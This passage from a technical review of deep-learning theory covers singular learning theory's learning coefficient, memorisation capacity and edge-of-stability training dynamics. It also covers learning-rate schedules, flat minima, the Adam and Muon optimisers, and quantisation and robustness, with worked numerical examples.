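The free energy trades accuracy against complexity. Suppose one solution has λ = 50, and another has λ = 100 but a loss lower by 0.001. The learner favours the simpler solution until 0.001n exceeds 50 log n, at about n = 670,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower λ.

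The same number, λ, also measures description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) considers messages that first describe a model and then use it to encode the data. It proves that some code of this kind produces messages only about λ log n longer than those of a code based on the true distribution. This code gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of weight space, because their weights can be specified less precisely.

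### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ are hard to compute. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a method for polynomial losses with two weights, and other researchers have formulas for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. For language models, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights, take small gradient steps with added noise, and record how much the average loss rises:

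estimated λ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

A smaller β lets the walk climb higher. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the formula gives d/2, as it should.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. They also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, as the theory predicts, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of training. The agreement is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither depended directly on the other.

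Several problems make the absolute values doubtful. Urdshals and colleagues found the theoretically recommended β = 1/log n too small for stable estimates, and other choices change the result. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that existing proofs that the sampling converges rely on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks. They tested samplers on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true λ is known. All the samplers could be accurate at some step size, but the basic one often diverged at that size, while versions that adapt the step for each weight were more reliable. In a small transformer, the basic sampler could give plausible but wrong values with no sign of error.

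*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a calibrated estimate of the learning coefficient of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network, but 157 ± 57 with settings that did not transfer. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. Comparisons between similar models are therefore safer than absolute values.

### How much a model can memorise

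Memory capacity is easier to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings. Such strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision added no capacity. Capacity for facts also grows linearly with model size, according to a 2024 study by Lu and others that Gan and colleagues describe.

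If larger models store information at the same rate, one with 7 billion parameters can memorise about 25 billion bits. That is 0.013 bits for each of LLaMA-2's 2 trillion training tokens. The model can still memorise some passages word for word, but it can't achieve a low average loss that way.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. On still larger datasets, they memorised less of each example and generalised more. Double descent began at about the point where the information in the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. This connects the classical puzzle to language models, although large models train on far more data than is needed to reach that point.

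Compression also affects memorised details and general patterns differently. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models either on number sequences produced by short formulas or on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones.

### Does training minimise complexity?

In all but the three smallest Pythia models, the estimated λ rose smoothly throughout training. If complexity means λ, this contradicts the literal version of a popular explanation of generalisation, that training finds the simplest function that fits the data. A Bayesian learner doesn't minimise λ alone either, because more data shifts its posterior towards solutions with lower loss, even when their λ is higher.

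A weaker claim is that training picks the simplest of the solutions with equal loss. Plain gradient descent doesn't always do this. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/4 where w₂ = 0 and 1/2 where w₁ = 0, so the solutions with w₂ = 0 are simpler. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps 2w₁² − w₂² constant. From (1, 1) it ends at (0.71, 0), a simpler solution, but from (0.5, 1) it ends at (0, 0.71), a more complex one. With starting points drawn uniformly from a square centred on the origin, about 35% of runs end at a more complex solution.

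Noise can change the outcome of gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that gradient descent with added random noise is pulled towards more singular solutions, with a force that grows without limit as it approaches them. According to the paper, there was little reason to expect this in advance. The result requires smooth (analytic) losses, which excludes networks with the common activation max(0, x). The added noise also differs from the noise in ordinary training, which comes from using a random batch of examples at each step.

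A preference for simple functions can also exist before training starts. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied small networks that classify strings of seven bits. When the weights are random, the probability that a network computes a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. It falls fast enough to offset the growing number of complex functions, since the number with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If all 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions on these strings were equally likely, random weights would nearly always produce a complex one, because most have no short description.

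Mingard and colleagues accurately predicted which functions gradient descent found by combining these probabilities with how well each function fits the data. Changing the scale of the initial weights weakened the preference for simple functions, and the networks then generalised worse on simple targets. In these experiments, training didn't need to minimise complexity, because most of the weights that fit the data computed fairly simple functions. The networks were far smaller than language models and had no attention, but transformers with random weights also favour simple functions, as measured by low sensitivity.

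## How gradient descent moves through the loss

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each gradient descent step. In classical theory, the largest stable learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. In neural networks, the curvature usually rises during training until the learning rate is at that limit.

### The stability limit

Suppose a single weight is at distance x from the minimum of the quadratic loss L = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so one step takes x to

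x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum with a growing error. For a learning rate of η = 0.05, the limit on a is 2/0.05 = 40.

- **Curvature 30.** The factor is −0.5. An error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and after ten steps it is about 0.001.
- **Curvature 50.** The factor is −1.5. An error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and after ten steps it is about 58.

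With many weights, a quadratic loss has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, and the error in each direction changes separately. If the curvature in any direction exceeds the limit, training diverges, so stability depends on the largest curvature, called the sharpness.

### What real networks do

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the full training set at every step and tracked the sharpness. The sharpness almost always rose while it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

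At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness soon reaches 2/η. The weights then begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spikes, but training doesn't diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stays at or just above 2/η, and the loss keeps falling over long periods despite short rises.

When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, changes the limit, and in runs with momentum the sharpness settled at the new limit. Training was slow at learning rates low enough to avoid the edge, taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison.

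Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it happens only when the sharpness at which training stabilises is higher than the initial sharpness.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't explain why training survives. A loss with two weights can:

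L(x, s) = ½sx² − 2s

Here s is the curvature in the x direction. The term −2s makes the loss fall as s rises, which imitates progressive sharpening. With η = 0.05, one step multiplies x by 1 − 0.05s and adds 0.05(2 − ½x²) to s. Training then goes through a cycle.

1. While x is close to 0, s rises by about 0.1 per step.
2. Once s passes 40, x oscillates with growing size. At s = 42, each step multiplies it by −1.1.
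3. When x is more than 2 from zero on either side, s starts to fall. At a distance of 4, it falls by 0.3 per step.
4. Once s is below 40, x shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the same feedback operates in general losses. Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. The gradient at distance x from the centre is approximately

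∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term causes the oscillation, and it averages out because x keeps changing sign. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Since x² is positive whether x is positive or negative, this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the oscillation grows.

Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent therefore stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The theorem assumes progressive sharpening, allows only one direction to reach that limit, and covers a limited number of steps, so it doesn't prove that training converges. Its predictions matched experiments on small networks, including a two-layer transformer, but some runs needed a more general version, especially those with logistic loss. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics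 with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses one simple function and explains why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

### The central flow

In practice, several directions often reach the limit together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predict only the average path. With one direction at the limit, this path follows

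dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². The second term acts as a penalty on curvature. Its strength follows from the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, and only one value of σ² makes that happen:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

In the two-weight example, this gives σ² = 4, so x is typically about 2 from zero and s stays at 40. The oscillation adds ½ × 40 × 4 = 80 to the average loss, so the measured loss is higher than the loss at the centre of the oscillation. The loss at the centre never rises along the central flow. If no direction is at the limit, σ² is zero and the path is ordinary steepest descent. If several directions are at the limit, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ².

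The researchers tested the central flow on six small architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a sequence transformer and Mamba, a state-space model. They used a subset of the CIFAR-10 images and a synthetic sorting task. The weights it predicted generally stayed close to the real ones, while those predicted by steepest descent drifted away. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations, even with three directions at the limit.

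The derivation of the central flow is heuristic, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments. The flow is less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes in the gradient, and in networks that use max(0, x). It is also less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than with squared error. Computing the flow takes too much computation for large networks.

Newer models restore some of the detail that averaging removes. *Edge Flow* (2026) tracks the size of the oscillation separately, so it reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives the central flow by averaging another such model, rod flow, over the cycles of self-stabilisation.

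### Adaptive methods

Most language models are trained with a form of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Stability then depends on the rescaled curvature, which also settles at a limit.

The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues derives a central flow for RMSProp. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the step size settles on average at 2/S, the largest stable value, where S is the sharpness. Oscillations enlarge the gradients, which shrinks the steps, so the method finds this value without measuring curvature. The learning rate then affects only how strongly the flow penalises curvature. A stronger penalty often slows training at first, but it leads to flatter regions where larger steps are stable. For example, halving the sharpness from 50 to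 25 raises the largest stable step from 0.04 to 0.08. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow, training was slower in the long run.

This theory does not cover momentum. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the theory of momentum methods as underdeveloped and proposes a model for Adam.

### Mini-batch noise

The sharpness of the average loss is not enough to determine whether ordinary training is stable, because the small random batches differ in curvature. Suppose half the batches have curvature 0 and half have curvature 70. At η = 0.05, the average curvature of 35 is below the limit of 40. But a step on the first kind of batch leaves the error unchanged, and a step on the second multiplies it by −2.5, so two steps typically make the error 2.5 times as large.

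*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) instead measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, then averages over batches. In its experiments, this *batch sharpness* levelled off at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss stayed lower. The paper proves that on a local quadratic model, training is unstable when batch sharpness is more than slightly above 2/η, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η.

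*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula for how far below the limit the full sharpness stays:

gap = ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, β is the strength of the force that opposes it, and σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Noise supplies some of the oscillation needed to hold the sharpness down, so the two forces balance at a lower sharpness. In the two-weight example, α = 2 and β = 1, so a noise variance of 400 gives a gap of 2.5. Halving the batch size doubles the variance and therefore the gap.

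### Tests on language models

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters and were trained with AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

They found some negative curvature throughout training, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. After the early phase, it was at most a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature. Even so, a quadratic model with any negative curvature diverges at every learning rate. For example, with curvature −2 and η = 0.05, each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1.1. The real loss stops curving downwards as the weights move, so training remains stable.

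To test for the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss at each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part. They then simulated training at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

Many checkpoints were this close to the limit, but not all. Training left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough, and stayed below it when batches were small. Training can also continue beyond the edge. At a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, it continued at about ten times the estimated limit, but ended with a higher loss.

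No theorem yet predicts these measurements for a realistic language model, and the measured models are small by current standards. *Taming Curvature* (2026) offers a way to track the rescaled curvature with less compute while training models with billions of parameters.

### Why the learning rate changes during training

A learning-rate schedule usually starts with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero. Damian and colleagues suggest that warm-up helps because small increases in the rate let self-stabilisation lower the sharpness gradually. If the rate started far above the stable limit, training might diverge before self-stabilisation could act.

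After warm-up, the common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the rest of the run, so the rate at each step depends on the planned length of the run. The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant and lowers it only near the end, in a phase called the cooldown. The loss drops suddenly during the cooldown.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains the drop by comparing the loss to a river valley. The weights bounce between steep walls while moving slowly along the river at the bottom. In a quadratic valley with d steep directions and gradient noise of variance σ² in each, the bouncing adds about dησ²/4 to the loss when the learning rate η is small. Cutting η to a tenth removes nine tenths of this extra loss but makes progress along the river ten times slower, so it makes sense to keep the rate high for most of training and lower it at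 the end.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows that the drop is also predicted by a much simpler theory, which covers convex losses that may have corners, such as |x|. With a constant step of 0.1, gradient descent on |x| can jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever because the slope doesn't shrink near 0, but smaller steps bring it closer to the minimum.

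Their bound on the remaining loss after T steps has the form c · DG/√T, where D is the initial distance to the minimum and G limits the size of the gradients. For 50,000 steps and the best learning rate for each schedule, c is about:

- 3.5 for a constant rate, rising slowly with T
- 2.2 for a constant rate with a cooldown over the last fifth
- 2.0 for a rate that falls in a straight line from the start

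The bound's shape closely matched the loss curves of a language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop. According to the bound, the best learning rate for a straight-line decay is about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown. Experiments on a model with 124 million parameters agreed almost perfectly, and the change lowered the final loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535. When the researchers doubled the length of a run, they used the theory to choose a new learning rate for the added steps, 0.525 times the original. This improved the loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken about 6% more training.

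The agreement is hard to explain because the theorem covers plain gradient descent with noise on convex losses, while language-model losses aren't convex and the models were trained with AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for it. Since the drop also appears in a convex problem with two weights, it isn't strong evidence for the river valley in particular.

### Do flat minima generalise better?

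A flat minimum has low sharpness. One argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a shift raises the loss less where it is flat. Large learning rates keep the sharpness low, and in an experiment by Damian and colleagues, they also improved accuracy on new data. But this correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement. Cohen and colleagues (2021) explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

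The main objection is that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function. In a network that uses max(0, x), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. For a network that outputs w₁w₂x, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has sharpness w₁² + w₂² at its minima. This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), yet both settings make identical predictions, including on new data.

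Gradient descent can't settle at every rescaled version of a minimum. At η = 0.05, it can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, or at (6, 1/6), where it is about 36, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is above 2/η = 40. The first two minima compute the same function despite their different sharpness, so sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. A measure that doesn't change under rescaling might do better, such as the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which is 1/2 at all three minima.

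Rescaling does change how well a network tolerates damage to its weights. Adding independent noise with variance 0.0001 to both weights raises the average loss by about 0.0001 at (1, 1) but by 0.005 at (10, 0.1). The evidence from language models is also clearest on this point. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models towards flatter minima, either by penalising sharpness directly or by using higher learning rates and shorter cooldowns. The resulting models had a better trade-off between learning new material and forgetting old material during fine-tuning, and were more robust to noise in the weights and to storing each weight in fewer bits.

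These results support the view that flatness makes models robust to changes in their weights, but they don't show that it improves predictions on new text. In language-model pretraining, any such improvement may be small. Schaipp and colleagues note that large models usually see their training data only once, so their loss on new text is already close to their training loss.

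## How the choice of optimiser affects performance and fragility

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For about a decade, most developers trained language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 instead used Muon, a method from 2024, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The choice of optimiser affects how fast the loss falls, and it may also affect how well the finished model tolerates rounding, attacks and further training.

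### Three update rules

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, computed on a random batch of text, and let η be the learning rate.

- **Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** takes the step W ← W − ηG.
- **Adam** keeps two running averages for each weight w with gradient g: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². It then takes the step w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
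- **Muon** keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, factorises it as M = UΣVᵀ, and takes the step W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

The factorisation is the singular value decomposition. U and V each describe a set of perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches vectors along those directions. Muon replaces all these factors with 1. It applies only to the matrices inside the layers, while AdamW usually handles the embeddings and the output layer. AdamW also applies weight decay, multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, and most versions of Muon now do the same.

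*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that several optimisers become steepest descent when their running averages are switched off. A small step Δ changes the loss by about the inner product of Δ and the gradient G. Steepest descent picks the step that lowers this estimate most within a size limit, so the step depends on the norm used to measure size.

| Optimiser | Size of a step | Steepest step |
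|---|---|---|
| SGD | Square root of the sum of squared entries | Proportional to −G |
| Adam | Largest entry | −η · sign(G) |
| Muon | Largest factor by which the step stretches any vector | −ηUVᵀ |

Muon measures the size of an update Δ by its spectral norm. This norm equals the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ Δx, so it limits how much one update can change a layer's output.

### Orthogonalising a two-by-two matrix

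Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 10 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, so its singular values are 10 and 1. The three rules scale the weaker direction very differently.

- The SGD step keeps the ratio of 10 to 1.
- Every entry of sign(G) is 1. This matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the weaker direction disappears.
- U and V are equal here, so UVᵀ is the identity matrix, which stretches both directions by 1.

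With each step rescaled to a spectral norm of 1, the estimated fall in loss per unit of learning rate is 10.1 for SGD, 10 for the sign matrix and 11 for Muon.

Computing this decomposition for every matrix at every step would be slow. Muon instead divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then applies a formula, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, five times. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give its standard form:

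X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Since (XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ, each pass replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves U and V unchanged. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The singular values in the example change as follows.

| Pass | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
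| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The values end up nearly equal, at about 0.7 rather than 1, and the learning rate can absorb this common factor. Small values grow about 3.4-fold per pass, so a value that starts at 0.0001 only reaches about 0.05 after five passes.

More accuracy seems to lower the loss slightly. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model and got a slightly lower loss with an exact decomposition than with the iteration. In a single run on a small model, Akhtar and colleagues used three passes instead of five, which saved 22% of the training time but raised the average validation loss by 0.74%.

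### Why Adam beats gradient descent on text

In 2024, two groups proposed different reasons for Adam's large advantage over SGD on language. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, by Frederik Kunstner and colleagues, attributes the advantage to rare words. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word is proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, those outside the 1,000 most common are individually rare but together make up about a third of the text.

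In a toy model, each word has its own weight and the loss ½πx², where π is the word's frequency and x is the weight's error. Gradient descent with step size η = 1/π for the most common word removes that word's error in one step. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the same step size takes about 693 steps to halve the error for the word ranked 1,000. Using only the sign of each gradient removes the factor π, so both weights move equally fast.

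Yushun Zhang and colleagues argue in *Why Transformers Need Adam* that Adam outperforms SGD on transformers because curvature varies across blocks of weights, such as the query matrices and the feed-forward layers. If one block has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, SGD needs a learning rate below 0.02 to stay stable in the first, and the error in the second then shrinks by less than 2% per step. Adam gives each weight its own step size, so high curvature in one block doesn't force small steps in another.

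Researchers can separate the explanations by changing either the data or the architecture and keeping the other fixed. Kunstner and colleagues trained image classifiers and even linear models on labels with heavy-tailed frequencies. Gradient descent fell behind Adam without any text or attention, and the gap remained when every step used the full training set, so noise from random batches wasn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD matched Adam on convolutional image networks, whose blocks have similar curvature, but not on transformers, including those for images. SGD also fell behind on simple networks altered to make their curvature uneven. Rare words are therefore enough to cause a gap, though one can also arise without them. The two causes can also act together, since uneven word frequencies produce uneven curvature in the output layer.

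Later work strengthened the first explanation but suggested that both are incomplete. In 2025, Kunstner and Francis Bach analysed a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows only as its square root. In the same year, Teodora Srećković and colleagues found that well-tuned SGD with momentum performs about as well as Adam on language when batches are small. Changing the batch size changes neither the text nor the architecture, so a full explanation must also account for batch size.

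*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that two simplified versions of Adam were at most 5% slower than AdamW: Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average, and Adam-mini, which uses one step size for each block of weights. This suggests that Adam doesn't need a precise step size for every weight. The result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Adam-mini treats each word's embedding as its own block and so also corrects for rare words.

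Akhtar and colleagues tested whether Muon helps more when some classes are rare. They trained image transformers on a balanced set and on one whose largest class had about 100 times as many examples as its smallest. Muon's test loss was 11.5% lower than AdamW's on the balanced set and 26.0% lower on the uneven one. But on the uneven set, Muon's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher overall and only 2.1 points higher on the rare classes, so faster learning of rare classes explains little of the gain. The uneven set was also much smaller, with 9,754 images to the balanced set's 45,000.

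### How much faster Muon trains

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), which introduced the Moonlight model, reported that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss. It attributed this to adding weight decay to the original method and correcting the size of each matrix's update.

Three later studies tested models of similar size. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers with unusually thorough tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned a small model and used theory to choose the settings for larger ones. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted scaling laws to more than 250 training runs.

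| Study | Parameters | Tuning | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | Update sizes matched to AdamW's | About 2× in computation |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | Repeated sweeps of each setting up to 0.5 billion, then extrapolation | At most 1.4× in tokens, falling to 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | Full tuning at 0.19 billion, then scaling rules | About 1.4× in computation, at every size |
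| Volkova and colleagues | 0.05 to 1.5 billion | Full tuning at 0.05 billion, then learning rates at each size | 2.08× in tokens for one model family, 1.41× for another |

### Why the gains shrink

Part of the original advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Many papers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone makes AdamW about twice as fast, and their best value for a similar model was 0.008. Small differences in loss matter because the loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computation.

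Using the same settings for both optimisers is also unfair, because their best settings change differently with width. A d × d matrix of ones stretches some vectors by a factor of d, so an Adam-like step has a larger effect in a wider model, and the learning rate should fall as 1/d. A Muon step stretches every vector by a factor of at most 1 at any width, so the learning rate for a square matrix can stay the same. When Qiu and colleagues gave Muon AdamW's rule, which scales both learning rate and weight decay as 1/width, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped from about 1.4× to less than 1.1×.

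This may explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues found, because they readjusted only Muon's learning rate as models grew, while Qiu and colleagues found that the weight decay should shrink too. A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also points to weight decay. Normalisation cancels the scale of many weight matrices, so only their direction matters. A step of length 1 turns a matrix of length 100 by about 0.01 radians, but a matrix of length 200 by only half as much. Weight decay limits the length of the matrices, so it also controls how fast their direction changes. When the researchers fixed the lengths of both the matrices and the steps, Muon's gain at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to 20–30%.

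In 2025, Wen and colleagues also predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They fitted a separate scaling law for each optimiser, and Volkova and colleagues show that such fits are unstable. One of AdamW's fitted coefficients varied so much when single runs were left out that its estimate was 4,966 ± 4,612.

Results from larger models don't support the forecast, although the comparisons are less controlled. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter model, which uses 8 billion parameters per token, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large. Its average score was higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The researchers matched the optimisers' update sizes instead of tuning each optimiser, and they increased the batch size gradually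 only in the Muon run.

Even when Muon needs fewer tokens, it may not save time, because each update takes more computation. Five Newton–Schulz passes on a matrix of width d take about 30d³ operations, while training on a batch of B tokens takes about 6d²B operations for the same matrix, so the overhead is about 5d/B. For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, this is 0.5%, which matches a theoretical estimate quoted in *Dion* (2025). *Dion* also notes that real systems at the time repeated some of the work on several processors, so the actual overhead was higher.

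The formula gives 47% for the larger language model of Akhtar and colleagues, which has 34 million parameters, a width of 384 and batches of 4,096 tokens. Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW on the same data, but its optimiser steps took 56% of the training time, and AdamW was slightly ahead when both had equal time. In Volkova and colleagues' study, Muon's gain was 2.08× in tokens but 1.01× in running time, although the second fit also indicated that Muon made a model perform as if it were 22% larger.

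AdamW also has an advantage when only a few configurations can be tried. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 configurations of each optimiser. For Muon, the validation loss of a randomly picked configuration was on average 13.7% higher than that of the best configuration. For AdamW, it was 7.5% higher.

### Different solutions at the same loss

In the 2025 position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions and We Should Leverage This*, Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimiser influences which solution training finds, as well as how quickly. They reject the assumption, made in speed comparisons, that two models with the same loss are equally good, and say that researchers should design optimisers with desirable solutions in mind.

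The two-weight loss ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)² shows how the choice of optimiser can affect predictions and robustness. Its gradient always points along (2, 1), so gradient descent from the origin ends at (2, 1). Sign descent changes both weights equally and ends at (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 2 and 1.67. An attacker who can change each coordinate of an input by up to 0.1 can shift the output by up to 0.30 for the first solution and 0.33 for the second.

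Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2025) prove in *Flavors of Margin* that, for a class of deep classifiers, each version of steepest descent with extremely small steps increases its own kind of margin. A margin is the correct answer's lead relative to the size of the weights. The theorem doesn't cover language models, whose training uses large steps and usually stops long before they fit their data perfectly.

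There is little sign that the optimiser affects ordinary generalisation in language models. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that the relationship between training loss and validation loss was about the same for every optimiser they tested. In the longest training runs at 1.2 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon. Differences between optimisers are more likely to appear when someone modifies the trained model.

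### Rounding the weights

Quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights in fewer bits, acts much like adding noise to the weights, so it does more damage where the loss curves more sharply. Rounding to the nearest multiple of r adds an error with a variance of about r²/12 to each weight. A few unusually large weights can increase the damage because the rounding grid must cover a wider range.

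*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Albert Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 2025) examined public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. As the learning rate decayed, rounding damaged the models more, even though validation loss fell. This effect was largely independent of the amount of training data. Learning rate decay was therefore a confounder in earlier studies, which had suggested that training on more data makes models more fragile. In the paper's own training runs of up to 100 billion tokens, changes to the training settings made models more tolerant of rounding.

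This may be because a lower learning rate allows training to settle in sharper regions, where the loss has higher curvature. The finding also means that a fair test of whether AdamW or Muon gives more robust models must match their learning-rate schedules as well as their losses.

### Compression and attacks

A matrix is easy to compress if a few singular values dominate, because an engineer can discard the rest. Melih Barsbey and colleagues showed in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that this structure can also help an attacker by making the model very sensitive in a few directions. Their bound applies whether the structure comes from an explicit penalty, the architecture or the training process.

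Consider two layers whose weight matrices have the same sum of squared singular values, 101. The first matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and the second has two equal singular values of about 7.1. Discarding the smallest singular value removes about 1% of the sum for the first matrix but half for the second. An input change of length 0.1 can move the first layer's output by up to 1.0, but the second's by only up to 0.71.

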